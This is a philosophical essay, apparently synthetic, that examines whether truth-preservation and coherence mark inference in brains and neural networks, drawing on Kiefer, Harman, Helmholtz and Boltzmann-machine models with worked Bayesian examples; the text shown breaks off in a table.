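# Are truth-preservation and coherence reliable marks of inference in neural mechanisms?

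## What does it mean to say that a neural mechanism infers?

Inference is the step from something a thinker accepts to something further, as when a detective concludes from footprints that someone visited, or a student draws a conclusion from two premises. Philosophers have mostly studied it in people who reason in words. Physiologists, psychologists and computer scientists also use the word for processes in brains and in artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units whose connections grow stronger or weaker in training. People have argued since the nineteenth century about whether such neural mechanisms infer in the full sense or do something else with similar-looking results. It would help to have marks by which to recognise an inference. Drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Harman, Kiefer (2017) proposes two in *Literal Perceptual Inference*. The process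 tends to lead from truths to truths, and it makes the whole set of representations more coherent.

### From rain to wet streets

Suppose a system takes in "it is raining" and puts out "the streets are wet". There are at least three ways to build it.

A system that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" might hold the rule "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and apply it to the premise. The rule and the premise are then both representations, inner states that stand for something. Or the system might have encountered rain and wet streets together so often that the state for one now triggers the state for the other. This is an association, a learned link between states that occurred together, and it needs no rule anywhere in the system. Or the system might be a lookup table, which stores an answer for each input. Someone entered "the streets are wet" beside "it is raining",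 and the system finds that line and copies the answer without working anything out.

All the systems give the same correct answer, so a tester can't tell them apart by the output or its truth, and has to change something and watch how they respond. Suppose each system is told that the council has put a glass roof over the high street. A system with rules can drop its conclusion about the high street at once, provided it also has a rule about roofs. The associative system keeps answering that the street is wet until enough rainy days on which it stays dry have weakened the link, and the table does so until somebody edits the relevant line.

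Unfortunately, a mechanism can pass this test without inferring. An associative network may have another link through which "roof" weakens "wet", and a bigger table may have a line for roofed streets in the rain. The main objection to the bigger table is its size. If the answer depends on 30 yes-or-no facts about things like weather, roofs and drains, a complete table has 2^30 lines, a little over a billion, and each further fact doubles it. Nobody would build a table that large to answer questions about streets, but a tester who sees only the answers is still assuming that the mechanism doesn't contain one.

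A process tracks statistics when its outputs follow regularities in past data, whether or not it derives those outputs from represented premises. A process can therefore both track statistics and infer, though people often contrast the two. A learned association tracks statistics, and so does a rule that someone worked out by watching the weather for a year.

Truth-preservation, one of Kiefer's two marks, is the tendency of a process to yield true outputs from true inputs, in possible cases as well as actual ones. Valid deduction always does this, and good induction usually does. In a town with no roofed streets, the rule, the association and the table all do well on the actual cases, so whether each one preserves truth depends mostly on the possible cases.

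A set of representations is coherent when its members are consistent and support one another. "It is raining", "the streets are wet" and "people are carrying umbrellas" form a coherent set. "It is raining", "Paris is in France" and "seven is prime" are consistent but unrelated, so they lack this mutual support. When the representations are probabilities, coherence means satisfying the axioms of probability. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain is incoherent.

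Truth-preservation and coherence both presuppose truth-evaluable states, meaning states that can be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate. Sentences clearly qualify, but it is a substantial claim that the firing of a nerve cell does. A cell's firing can be inaccurate if it represents the brightness of one patch of the scene, but not if it is merely an effect of the light. Kiefer accepts that if the inputs to perception are not truth-evaluable, perception is not inference in his sense.

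### One word in several trades

Part of the dispute comes from the different meanings of "infer". In ordinary and philosophical use, to infer is to draw a conclusion from premises. A statistician infers by generalising from a sample, such as from a thousand voters to the electorate, or by reasoning from data to their hidden causes, such as from a shadow on a scan to a tumour. In machine learning the word usually means prediction, as Højer (2025) notes in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, and engineers use it for running a trained model on a new input.

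Engineers say a network infers whenever somebody runs it, even if it has become a lookup table. Statisticians say it infers if its output estimates something unobserved. Meeting either condition does not show that the network draws conclusions. These senses are easy to confuse because "the network performs inference" means different things depending on who says it, and it may be true in only one sense. Højer recommends "inference" over "reasoning" for language models because it carries no psychological connotations, whereas Kiefer, writing about perception, uses "inference" with those connotations.

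Accounts differ on how much inference in the full sense requires. Laukaityte and Colombo, in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, describe a traditional view on which inference is a reflective activity, where the reasoner draws a conclusion because they take other statements to support it. This requires language and consciousness, so it excludes cells, most animals and the early stages of vision. Their own, much wider definition is that an inference is a transition from input and current representations to an output representation that can be evaluated as more or less rational given what matters to the organism. By this definition, parts of a brain can infer, and perhaps some machines can too.

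They argue for the wider definition partly because psychologists, biologists and neuroscientists have done good research using it. That seems a fair reason for scientists to keep using the word, but a weaker reason to think that everything it covers is one kind of process. Physicists also use the word "work" successfully, but they mean something different by it than we do when we talk about someone's job.

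Both camps could accept, as a starting point, that inference is a change from some representations to others in which the later ones are drawn from the earlier. They disagree about what "drawn from" requires beyond one state causing the next.

### Helmholtz's unconscious conclusions

The wide use goes back to the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz (1821–1894), who completed his *Handbook of Physiological Optics* in 1867. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the medieval scholar Ibn al-Haytham had the idea more than 800 years earlier, but later scientists took up Helmholtz's version.

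Helmholtz's problem was that nerve signals carry too little information to determine what is out there. Patton explains in *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology* that he saw a nerve fibre as something like an insulated telegraph wire, which carries only the degree of its own stimulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes an example of his from 1868. If you touch a table with two fingers and feel a grain of sand under each, you suppose that there are two grains. If you put the two fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may give the same sensations of touch, but you suppose that there is one grain. Helmholtz traced the difference to the awareness of where the fingers are.

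In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, Helmholtz described perception as a syllogism. The minor premise is a new sense impression. The major premise is a rule learned from earlier experiences. The person has long forgotten those experiences, and no one need ever have stated the rule as a proposition. The conclusion is what the person perceives.

But Helmholtz's major premise, a rule learned through repetition and never put into a sentence, sounds much like the association between rain and wet streets. He even calls these processes "connections of ideas" in the same passage. So he used the vocabulary of premises and conclusions to describe what could be an associative mechanism, and whether that vocabulary adds anything is still disputed.

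Helmholtz himself had doubts about the vocabulary. In the *Handbook* he conceded that people would probably always question whether the mental activity in perception resembles the activity in conscious reasoning, but he thought the similarity of their results was beyond doubt. By 1878 he had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference" for a different reason. Schopenhauer and his followers had used the same name for an idea that Helmholtz considered obscure and unjustified, and he did not want readers to confuse the two. He still held that the elementary processes in perception are the real basis of all thought, though he granted that they lack the certainty and refinement of scientific inference.

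Similar results are a weak basis for saying that a mechanism infers, since the lookup table produces them too. Helmholtz and the physiologist Ewald Hering, for example, both knew that the brain merges the two eyes' images into one, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they did not disagree about the measurements. But Helmholtz explained the merging by learned unconscious inferences, while Hering explained it by an automatic, inborn disposition.

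### Why inference is not implication

Inference may be hard to find in a mechanism's outputs, and a logical pattern such as modus ponens may not identify it either. Modus ponens can be stated as a rule for inference: from P and "if P then Q", infer Q. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that this confuses implication with inference. Implication is a relation between propositions. P and "if P then Q" imply Q because they cannot both be true while Q is false. Modus ponens describes this relation, whereas inference is a process that changes what a system believes.

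A person should not always infer what her beliefs imply. Suppose someone hears drops on the window and believes that it is raining. She also believes that if it is raining, the streets are wet. Then she looks out and sees that the street is dry. Her two beliefs still imply that it is wet, but the sensible thing is to give one of them up. Perhaps the drops came from a neighbour's hose and it is not raining, or perhaps the street now has a roof and the conditional was false. Either way, she has made a good inference by refusing the step that modus ponens seemed to require. The three beliefs (rain, the conditional, a dry street) cannot all be true, but logic does not determine which one she should drop.

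Harman gives other exceptions. Any belief implies endless trivialities, and storing them all would leave a finite mind no room for anything else. Accepting implications can also lead from probable beliefs to an improbable one. Ten independent beliefs that are each 90% probable imply their conjunction, but the probability that all ten are true is about 35%.

Harman also discusses Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises, and accepts that they imply the conclusion, but still does not draw it. Achilles keeps adding the missing principle as another premise, which never helps. On the reading Harman finds right, the tortoise lacks a disposition to draw the conclusion. In the rain example, even the system with the explicit rule must at some point go from one state to the next without consulting a further rule about how to apply rules. Every inferring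 system therefore has some bare dispositions to pass from one state to another, so having one cannot be what disqualifies the associative system.

### Inference by degrees

The woman at the window need not drop a belief outright. She can become less sure of it, and the standard rule for how much less is Bayes's rule. In odds form it reads:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false)

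H is a hypothesis and E is evidence. The odds before the evidence are the prior odds, the fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, and the result is the posterior odds.

Suppose someone wakes to wet streets and wonders whether it rained in the night. Rain falls on one night in five, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The streets are wet on 90% of mornings after rain, and on 15% of mornings without it, because cleaning lorries spray them. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, 90 ÷ 15 = 6, gives posterior odds of 6 to 4, or a 60% probability that it rained. This is inference in the statistician's sense, which is reasoning from an effect to its hidden cause.

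In a month when it rains every other night, the prior odds of rain are even, and the same wet streets raise them to 6 to 1, or about 86%. A system that combines a prior with a likelihood ratio will change its answer when the prior changes, while a system that has simply stored "60%" as the response to "wet streets" will still answer 60%. Testing a system under a new prior is therefore again more informative than collecting any number of correct answers under the old one. Even so, outputs that follow Bayes' rule don't prove that the system represents a prior and a likelihood ratio internally and multiplies them.

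Harman doubts that creatures like us could work this way in general, because the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. For the 30 yes-or-no facts about streets, a full set of probabilities needs a number for every combination but one, which is again over a billion numbers. So an exact and fully general Bayesian brain is implausible for the same reason as a giant lookup table. A mechanism that infers by degrees presumably approximates.

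### A definition or a piece of evidence

A mark of inference can be offered as a definition or as evidence. If we define inference as, for example, a process that preserves truth or raises coherence, a single clear counterexample refutes the definition. A mark offered as evidence can still be useful when it has exceptions. Fever is evidence of infection even though each can occur without the other, and those exceptions determine how strong the evidence is.

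A mark's value as evidence of inference depends on how often it gives false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a process that shows the mark without inferring, and the lookup table that truthfully reports wet streets may be an example. A false negative is a process that infers without showing the mark, and a person who reasons carefully from a badly mistaken rule may be one. We can calculate the mark's value with Bayes's rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of inferring processes preserve truth and so do 60% of other processes. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so learning that a process preserves truth raises the probability that it infers from 50% to 60%. If only 5% of other processes preserve truth, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises from 50% to about 95%.

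These rates depend on which processes we compare. Engineers usually train artificial networks to give right answers, so a network that doesn't infer may well pass a test of truth-preservation far more often than an arbitrary natural process would. Passing the test could therefore be strong evidence of inference among natural processes but weak evidence among trained networks.

Counting the errors is also awkward, because to call something a false positive, one must already know by other means that it does not infer. Nobody has an agreed independent test, so in practice people rely on cases that seem clear, such as a person working through a proof for inference and a table of stored answers for its absence. Kiefer uses his marks to say what inference is, so any convincing counterexample counts against his account. An experimenter who uses the same marks as evidence can accept a few counterexamples,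 but then needs to give some account of how often the marks mislead.

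## Why might truth-preservation and coherence be marks of inference?

Kiefer defines inference by truth-preservation and coherence, so he needs a reason for choosing them over other marks. His argument starts from the older question of what inference is, if it is not the step-by-step application of logical rules. Harman (1973) answered that a person who infers revises her whole view of the world at once to make it more coherent. Kiefer adds truth-preservation to explain why such a revision is rational.

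### A whole view in, a whole view out

The lottery paradox is a problem for the usual picture of inference, in which a reasoner applies a rule to a few premises and adds one conclusion to her beliefs. Suppose a lottery sells 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win, so each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If a reasoner may accept anything that probable, she may accept that ticket 1 will lose, then the same of ticket 2, and so on until she has accepted that no ticket will win, which she knows to be false. No step looks worse than the others. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery would raise the same problem.

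Harman avoids the lottery paradox by not dividing inference into steps. In his account, the premises are everything a person believed before the inference, and the conclusion is everything she believes afterwards. Believing that ticket 1 will lose while leaving the other tickets open is no better than believing the same of ticket 2, so she has no ground for adopting either belief. Believing that every ticket will lose contradicts what she knows about the lottery. She can still think that each ticket will probably lose without concluding that any particular ticket will lose.

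The choice between whole views depends on explanatory coherence and conservatism. For Harman, a view is more coherent when it is more complete, less ad hoc and more plausible. Conservatism means changing as little as possible. Take the woman at the window, who believes that it is raining because she hears drops, that rain wets the streets, and that the street she sees is dry. Logic didn't determine which of these three beliefs she should drop, but her other beliefs can. If she knows that her neighbour hoses down his car on Saturdays and that today is Saturday, she can attribute the drops to his hose and give up only the belief that it is raining. If she remembers months of building work overhead, she can explain the dry street by a roof and keep believing that it is raining.

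Harman has another argument for a single step. Your friend Donald tells you that he is spending the summer in Italy, and you see him off at the airport. He is in Italy, but he has arranged for someone to post you letters from San Francisco, and they lie unopened on your table. Harman judges that your belief that Donald is in Italy is true but isn't knowledge. From cases like this he concludes that anyone who infers something must also infer that she is not missing any undermining evidence. If she had to infer that first, she would need a similar assurance about that inference, and so on without end, so she has to accept the conclusion and the assurance together. The argument depends on judgments about knowledge that Harman himself expects some readers to find hard to make. It also needs more assumptions than the lottery and dry street examples do, and Kiefer puts it in a footnote because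 it needs so many.

Harman recommends the least change that will maximise explanatory coherence. Read literally, this lets conservatism only break ties, so a person should overturn half her beliefs for a tiny gain in coherence. Kiefer treats the two as competing principles, which is more sensible but requires knowing how much gain in coherence justifies a given amount of change, and Harman doesn't say. He admits he can't be very precise about any of the factors that affect coherence. He even lets a person's interests affect what she can infer. Someone who simply wonders whether the butler's lottery ticket will lose can't conclude that it will, but a detective may conclude that the butler is the murderer as part of an account in which he didn't win the lottery, since a win would have removed his motive.

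People also reason from things they don't believe, for example when they work out what would follow if the council abolished parking fees. Kiefer therefore replaces belief with acceptance, a weaker attitude that includes supposing something for the sake of argument, and he no longer requires every inference to take account of everything the reasoner accepts. A deduction then counts as a revision of a very small set of acceptances. This covers more of what people call inference, but it risks bringing back the lottery paradox. If a reasoner is allowed to consider only the facts about ticket 1, she can conclude that it will lose. Kiefer's partial answer is that reasoning from a supposition still draws on background beliefs.

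### What coherence requires beyond consistency

Kiefer draws on Laurence BonJour's 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* to explain what coherence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists BonJour's five criteria. A coherent set of beliefs is logically consistent. Its beliefs about what is probable also fit its other beliefs. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that rain today is highly improbable doesn't contradict herself, but her beliefs are less coherent as a result. Coherence increases with the number and strength of the inferential connections among the beliefs. It decreases when the beliefs fall into clusters with few connections between them, and when they include anomalies that nothing else in the set explains.

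General explanations meet these criteria well. For example, "Rain wets whatever it falls on" connects beliefs about streets, washing and umbrellas that would otherwise be largely unrelated.

BonJour has no rule for combining the criteria into one score, so if one view has more connections and another has fewer anomalies, his account leaves open which is more coherent. A larger set of beliefs will also usually contain more connections just because it is larger, since ten beliefs form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs, but this only partly corrects for size. If one pair in five has a connection, the ten beliefs have 9 connections, or 0.9 per belief, while the twenty have 38, or 1.9 per belief. Dividing by the number of possible pairs would remove the effect.

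Circularity is a more serious worry for Kiefer. BonJour explains coherence partly by inferential connections, so if Kiefer then explains inference as a process that raises coherence, he uses inference to explain inference. He can avoid this with Harman's distinction between implication and inference, because a connection between two beliefs can be a relation between propositions that holds whether or not anyone draws a conclusion. C. I. Lewis defined coherence this way in 1946, calling a set coherent if the other members taken together make each member more probable.

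The encyclopedia illustrates this with three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None follows logically from the other two, so the set fails A. C. Ewing's older, stricter definition, but any two make the third more likely. Lewis's definition needs only probabilities, so Kiefer could use it without circularity. But it would not capture the explanatory coherence Harman wanted. Rain and wet streets each make the other more probable, but the rain explains the wet streets, not the other way round.

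*A graded Bayesian coherence notion* formalises BonJour's concept of coherence using confirmation theory and graph theory, and it allows both logical and probabilistic consistency to come in degrees. BonJour later gave up coherentism, the theory that coherence is what justifies beliefs. The chapter *Coherentism* quotes him calling it "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" in 1999. Even if he was right to reject it, we can still use his list to say what coherence is.

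### Why truth comes in

Coherence alone does not distinguish inference from other causes of belief, because a blow to the head might, by luck, make someone's beliefs more coherent. According to the philosopher Paul Boghossian, the difference is that someone who infers takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws it for that reason. The philosopher John Broome also requires that the step from premises to conclusion seem right to her.

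Kiefer finds these conditions too demanding. An animal might reason without having any attitude to its own reasoning, and a person can wake from a nap with the solution to a problem, presumably because she went on reasoning in her sleep. So he looks for the difference in the transition itself. He calls a psychological process rational to the extent that we can expect it to preserve truth, in merely possible cases as well as actual ones. The blow to the head doesn't count as rational because it would have produced the same beliefs if the facts had been different. Taking the premises to support the conclusion may be no more than a disposition to draw the conclusion from them. Systematic errors of reasoning are an obvious difficulty for this view, and Kiefer's preferred reply is that the reasoner has misrepresented the problem and then reasoned well about the wrong one.

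Kiefer does not claim that truth-preservation separates inference from association. If the streets are wet 90% of the times it rains, then "it is raining" supports "the streets are wet" to degree 0.9. The strength of a learned association depends on the same proportion among the cases the learner has observed. Kiefer therefore accepts that simple inductions may be indistinguishable from associations. Eric Mandelbaum has suggested that associations differ by being symmetrical, so that if thinking of rain brings wet streets to mind, thinking of wet streets also brings rain to mind. Kiefer replies that on standard models of learning in the brain, a connection from one nerve cell to another strengthens when the first fires just before the second, which makes the connection one-directional.

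### Truth by degrees

A belief held to degree 0.6 is not true or false in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how a change from 0.2 to 0.6 could preserve truth. Kiefer begins with a likeness between logic and probability. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and the basic operations of logic become arithmetic:

| Expression | Truth value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A × B | p(A) × p(B) |
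| A or B | A + B − (A × B) | p(A) + p(B) − p(A) × p(B) |
| not A | 1 − A | 1 − p(A) |

When every probability is 0 or 1, the last two columns agree, so these operations of logic look like a special case of probability.

The rules for "and" and "or" hold only if A and B are independent, as Kiefer notes. Rain and wet streets are not independent. In the earlier example, rain falls on 20% of nights, and the streets are wet on 90% of mornings after rain and 15% of other mornings, so they are wet on 30% of mornings overall. The product rule gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% for a rainy night followed by wet streets, but the correct figure is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.

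This restriction matters because evidence bears on a hypothesis only when the two are dependent. A system that always multiplied probabilities as in the table would never learn anything about rain from wet streets. The general rule is p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). Kiefer's comparison still holds under this rule, because a proposition with probability 0 or 1 is independent of every other.

He then suggests treating probabilities as frequencies in a set of situations. Out of 100 mornings, 30 are wet and 18 of those follow rain, which gives the same 60% as the odds calculation. If the input frequencies are correct, the 60% is correct too, because the rest is arithmetic. In that sense Bayes's rule preserves truth as strictly as a valid deduction does. Someone who goes further and concludes that it rained will be wrong on 12 of the 30 wet mornings.

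Kiefer also treats a person's degrees of belief as frequencies over the possible worlds that her evidence leaves open. We can't count these worlds as we can count mornings, and each must be given a weight. If her prior opinions supply the weights, Bayes's rule gives the right answer by construction, however strange those opinions are. Her new probabilities are then correct only in the sense that they cohere with her old ones.

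### Do the marks come to the same thing?

Kiefer makes the stronger claim that, for large collections of representations, preserving truth amounts to maximising coherence. He gives no derivation, but part of one is easy to supply. Truths can't contradict one another, so a process that always turned true sets of beliefs into true sets would never turn a true set into an inconsistent one.

The rest of the claim is harder to defend. A birdwatcher who sees a penguin in the high street and believes it is there gains a true belief, but her view becomes less coherent because nothing else in it explains the penguin. A detective who explains the missing silver, the muddy footprints and the butler's new watch with a single theory makes her view more coherent, even if the theory is false. Kiefer could reply that he is describing a tendency over large sets, but he would then have to assume that coherent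 views tend to be true, which epistemologists dispute.

Inconsistent beliefs cause a different problem. The woman's beliefs about the drops, the rule and the dry street can't all be true, so she would meet the requirement to get true outputs from true inputs whatever she concluded, even that the moon is made of cheese. Most large collections of beliefs probably contain some inconsistency, so the problem is greatest for the collections Kiefer's claim is about. He rightly points out that dropping a belief can be a way to avoid believing something false, but a person who dropped all her beliefs would avoid falsehood completely. Coherence rules out both arbitrary conclusions and having no beliefs, because it requires a view that is consistent, connected and more complete. This seems a better reason to want both marks than the claim that they coincide.

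### Can the inputs be true or false?

All of this assumes that the states involved can be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate. That is easy to grant for beliefs, but Kiefer also wants to include perception, which begins with things like the activity of retinal cells.

In a passage from his 2010 book that Kiefer quotes, the philosopher Tyler Burge denies that sensation serves as data or evidence. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Origins of Objectivity*, a review of that book, his reason is that mere sensation cannot get things right or wrong. We can invent accuracy conditions for it, as we can for a thermostat or a plant, but they are trivial and do nothing to explain the state. Burge does think that perception proper can be right or wrong. In *Perception*, he distinguishes perceiving from sensing, and perceptual representation from the kind that information theory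 describes. His dividing line is perceptual constancy, as when a sheet of paper keeps looking white while the light on it changes. If he is right, perception has a conclusion that can be true or false, but the process that leads to it starts without premises.

Orlandi's *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* extends the doubt to everything in vision before the finished percept. Its example is a picture of shaded discs, which most people see as bumps lit from above, although hollows lit from below would produce the same image. On the Bayesian explanation, the visual system settles on bumps because it assumes that light comes from above and perhaps that objects tend to be convex.

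Orlandi accepts that the percept of a bump is a representation, because it guides action, can be mistaken, and has some independence from what is present, since the picture is flat. Orlandi argues that earlier states merely track the light and pass on its effects, so they are detectors, like the immune cells that respond to damaged skin. The assumption about light is a bias, which might be only a connection through which activity in one group of neurons makes activity in another more likely.

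Two observations support this reading. The supposed assumptions operate only in vision, not in the rest of a person's thinking, and they resist contrary evidence, since illusions persist after we learn that they are illusions. Orlandi adds that scientists have built Bayesian models of retinal cells in salamanders and rabbits, and that such cells can behave as if they were testing hypotheses without doing so. This last point seems right, and it applies to any mechanism whose outputs happen to follow Bayes's rule.

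The case for calling early visual states mere detectors is weaker. Orlandi says that these states don't guide what the person does, but elsewhere in the same paper allows the relevant kind of action to include mental action, such as inference. Whether early visual states guide inference is the question in dispute, so we can't assume that they don't in order to argue that they don't represent. Their narrow range of uses is also weak evidence that they don't represent. Kiefer observes that some beliefs play a limited part in reasoning too, and we should expect a state that concerns only an edge at one place in the visual field to have few uses.

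Kiefer's main reply is that a part can represent because of its place in a whole. A dot on a town plan stands for the station because its position among the other dots matches the station's position among the other buildings. A model represents structurally when its parts correspond to parts of the world and preserve the relations among them. In the layered models of perception that Kiefer defends, states at different levels correspond to causes that change at different speeds, so they are about things beyond the eye. The same layers can also model absent things, as in imagery, dreams and hallucinations, which gives them the independence that Orlandi asks for.

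Orlandi discusses map-like representations and denies that priors, or the units in neural networks, are of this kind. Kiefer's claim that Orlandi doesn't consider this possibility is therefore not quite fair. But Orlandi examines the parts one at a time, and parts that aren't maps individually can form one together, as the dots on a map do. Kiefer's reply therefore has some force for the middle layers of vision.

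The argument has less force for the input, where Burge's objection applies. The pattern of activity in the retina matches the scene, but so does the image on the back wall of a camera obscura, and we don't attribute mistakes to the wall. Kiefer suggests treating an image as an array of small claims, each giving the light intensity at one point. This shows that we can write down accuracy conditions for the input. Burge agrees, but objects that these conditions explain nothing.

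### The charge of triviality

A roof gutter doesn't infer anything, but it passes both tests if we are generous about what its states mean. If water on the roof means "it is raining" and water in the downpipe means "the drain is filling", then true inputs lead to true outputs, and would still do so in different weather. The states are also consistent and support one another.

Kiefer treats the units of an early neural network by Hinton and Sejnowski as propositions, and he admits that he has in effect claimed that any system of interdependent variables can be read this way. He replies that his account is only as trivial as the requirement that the states be truth-evaluable. On this view, the gutter fails to infer only because its states don't represent anything. He thinks requiring structural representation may even exclude simple feedforward systems, in which signals travel only from input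 to output.

This answer is consistent, but it means that the two marks don't help separate minds from gutters. A theory of representation has to do that, and structural matching is a poor candidate by itself because matches are easy to find. For example, four books in a stack match the four floors of a house. Kiefer concedes in a note that structural matching comes in degrees and may not give a firm boundary. Adding Orlandi's conditions would help by ruling out the stack, which doesn't guide anyone's action and can't misrepresent the house. If someone used the books to plan a fire escape, the books might then represent the floors.

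Kiefer also asks why we should want a more discriminating notion of inference if a thin one covers every uncontroversial case. This is reasonable for someone building a general theory of perception, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether an unfamiliar mechanism infers. She must first find out whether its states represent anything, and she can't use the marks to do that.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026), a philosophical preprint, distinguishes three things that people often call representation. A state carries natural information when it varies reliably with something else, as the level in a rain gauge varies with rainfall. A state is a statistical encoding when it compresses regularities in data, as the internal states of a trained neural network do. A state is a content-manipulable representation when it stands for a particular target,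 the system uses it in ways that depend on what it is about, and it can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer.

By this standard the gutter and the rain gauge carry information but don't represent. A broken thermostat gets the temperature wrong for the householder, but probably not for itself. Predictive models of the brain look like better candidates, because they contain signals that register a mismatch between expectation and input. But Orlandi also objects that these signals concern only the brain's internal states, and so don't show that the brain is wrong about the world.

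Wu doubts that the leading theories can explain how a physical system first comes to have content-manipulable representations. Predictive processing, for example, explains perception with a model that already contains expectations about the world. Wu thinks large language models make the question urgent, since they perform well without clearly having such representations. It is also hard to test whether a system uses a state for its content or for its position in a statistical space, because training tends to make the two correspond.

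Frances Egan, whom Wu discusses, thinks that when theorists attribute content to a mental state, they are positing it rather than describing something intrinsic to the state. If both her view and Kiefer's account are right, whether a mechanism infers depends partly on how theorists find it useful to describe it.

Wu lists rule-governed inference among the typical signs that a system has content-manipulable representations. Kiefer, however, holds that a process can't count as inference unless its states already represent. An experimenter who combined the two views could treat a network's inference as evidence of representation, and then treat the representation as grounds for calling the process inference. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, she needs separate evidence of representation, such as the system using a state to deal with something absent, or detecting and correcting its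 own mistakes about it.

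## How does a neural network raise the coherence of its representations?

Even if a network's units represent things, it isn't obvious how the network could do what Harman describes. On his account, a person revises her whole view at once, but a unit in a network receives signals only from its neighbours. Kiefer's main example of how such units could revise the whole network's representations is Hinton and Sejnowski's model of vision in *Optimal Perceptual Inference* (1983), in which every unit follows the same local rule. The rule tends to lower the network's energy, a single number for the whole network that Kiefer reads as a measure of incoherence.

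### Units, weights and energy

Each unit stands for a proposition, such as "it rained in the night", and is on (1) when the network currently accepts that proposition and off (0) when it does not. Some units stand for evidence, and signals from outside set their states. The others stand for hypotheses that might explain the evidence. Each connection between units has a weight. According to *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines* (1985), a positive weight means that two hypotheses tend to support each other, and a negative weight means that, other things being equal, the network should not accept both. Each unit also has a bias, which makes it more or less likely to be on, whatever the states of the units connected to it.

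The energy of a combination of states is:

energy = −(sum over connected pairs of weight × state × state) − (sum over units of bias × state)

When two units are both on, they lower the energy if the weight between them is positive and raise it if the weight is negative. A unit that is off contributes nothing.

No unit needs access to this total. A unit's net input is its bias plus the weights from those neighbours that are on, and switching the unit on lowers the energy by exactly that amount. The unit then comes on with this probability:

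probability of being on = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−net input))

This is the sigmoid function, which has an S-shaped graph. A net input of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. The rule is loosely modelled on nerve cells, whose firing rate rises with membrane voltage along a similar curve.

The network settles by repeatedly updating its units one at a time while the evidence stays fixed. Individual units keep flipping, but eventually the share of time the network spends in each combination of states stops changing. That share is then proportional to e^(−energy), so combinations with low energy are the most common. The probability of a hypothesis is how often its unit is on, and the network doesn't store it as a number.

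This requires the connection between two units to have the same weight in both directions. Hinton explains in *Hopfield nets and simulated annealing* that symmetric connections give a network a global energy, while other networks with feedback may oscillate or behave chaotically. For example, if unit A always copies unit B, and B always does the opposite of A, both units will keep switching on and off forever.

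### Bayes's rule in one unit

Suppose the wet streets are now in a town with more cleaning lorries, so they are wet after 30% of nights without rain. Rain still falls on 20% of nights and leaves the streets wet 90% of the time. On a wet morning, the prior odds of rain are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. On a dry morning, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or one seventh, so the odds fall to 1 to 28, a probability of 3%.

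A unit adds its inputs, while Bayes's rule multiplies odds, but taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

We turn log odds back into a probability by calculating 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds)). This is the sigmoid rule with log odds in place of net input, so if a unit's net input equals the log odds of its hypothesis, the unit is on with the probability given by Bayes's rule.

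In the simplest version of Kiefer's account, the bias encodes the prior and the weight encodes the likelihood ratio. Here the bias would be −1.39 and the weight 1.10 (the natural logarithms of 1/4 and 3). On a wet morning they add to −0.29, which gives the correct 43%. But on a dry morning the evidence unit is off and contributes nothing, so the rain unit stays at 20% when it should drop to 3%. Kiefer says in a note that the weights and biases must also capture the effect of the evidence being false, but leaves out the details.

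The remedy in this example is to set the bias to the log of the odds on a dry morning. Those odds are 1 to 28, so the bias is −3.33. The weight has to raise the net input to −0.29 when the evidence is on, so it is 3.04. The unit then gives 43% when the evidence is on and 3% when it is off.

Kiefer's note also raises the difficulty that the weights are symmetric but the relation between evidence and hypothesis in Bayes's rule isn't. The new weight is the log of 21 because the odds of rain are 21 times higher on wet mornings than on dry ones. The odds of wet streets are also 21 times higher after rain than without it (9 to 1 against 3 to 7), so the same weight works in both directions. If the wet-streets unit has a bias of −0.85, switching on "rain" makes "wet" 90% probable, and switching on "wet" makes "rain" 43% probable.

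This complicates Mandelbaum's suggestion that associations are symmetrical and inferences are not. The link between the two units is symmetrical, as he expects of an association, yet the network draws a stronger conclusion in one direction than in the other. Someone who tested the network's answers would therefore classify the link differently from someone who inspected its weights.

When there are several pieces of evidence, adding their contributions matches Bayes's rule only if they are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose a designer adds a unit for "the pavement is wet" and gives that evidence a likelihood ratio of 3 as well, although the street and the pavement always get wet together. On a wet morning, the network then computes odds of 9 to 4, or a 69% chance of rain, because it counts the same evidence twice.

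### Settling on a false constraint

Now suppose the network also has a unit for a rival explanation, "the cleaning lorries came". On a wet morning, the rain unit has a net input of −0.29 and the lorry unit has one of 0.4. The connection between them has a weight of −2, because the council usually keeps the lorries in when it rains. For each of the four combinations of the two units' states, the table gives the energy and the share of time the network spends in that combination, first with this weight and then with its sign reversed.

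| Rain | Lorries | Energy (weight −2) | Share of time | Energy (weight +2) | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 29% | 0 | 9% |
| on | off | 0.29 | 22% | 0.29 | 7% |
| off | on | −0.40 | 44% | −0.40 | 13% |
| on | on | 1.89 | 4% | −2.11 | 72% |

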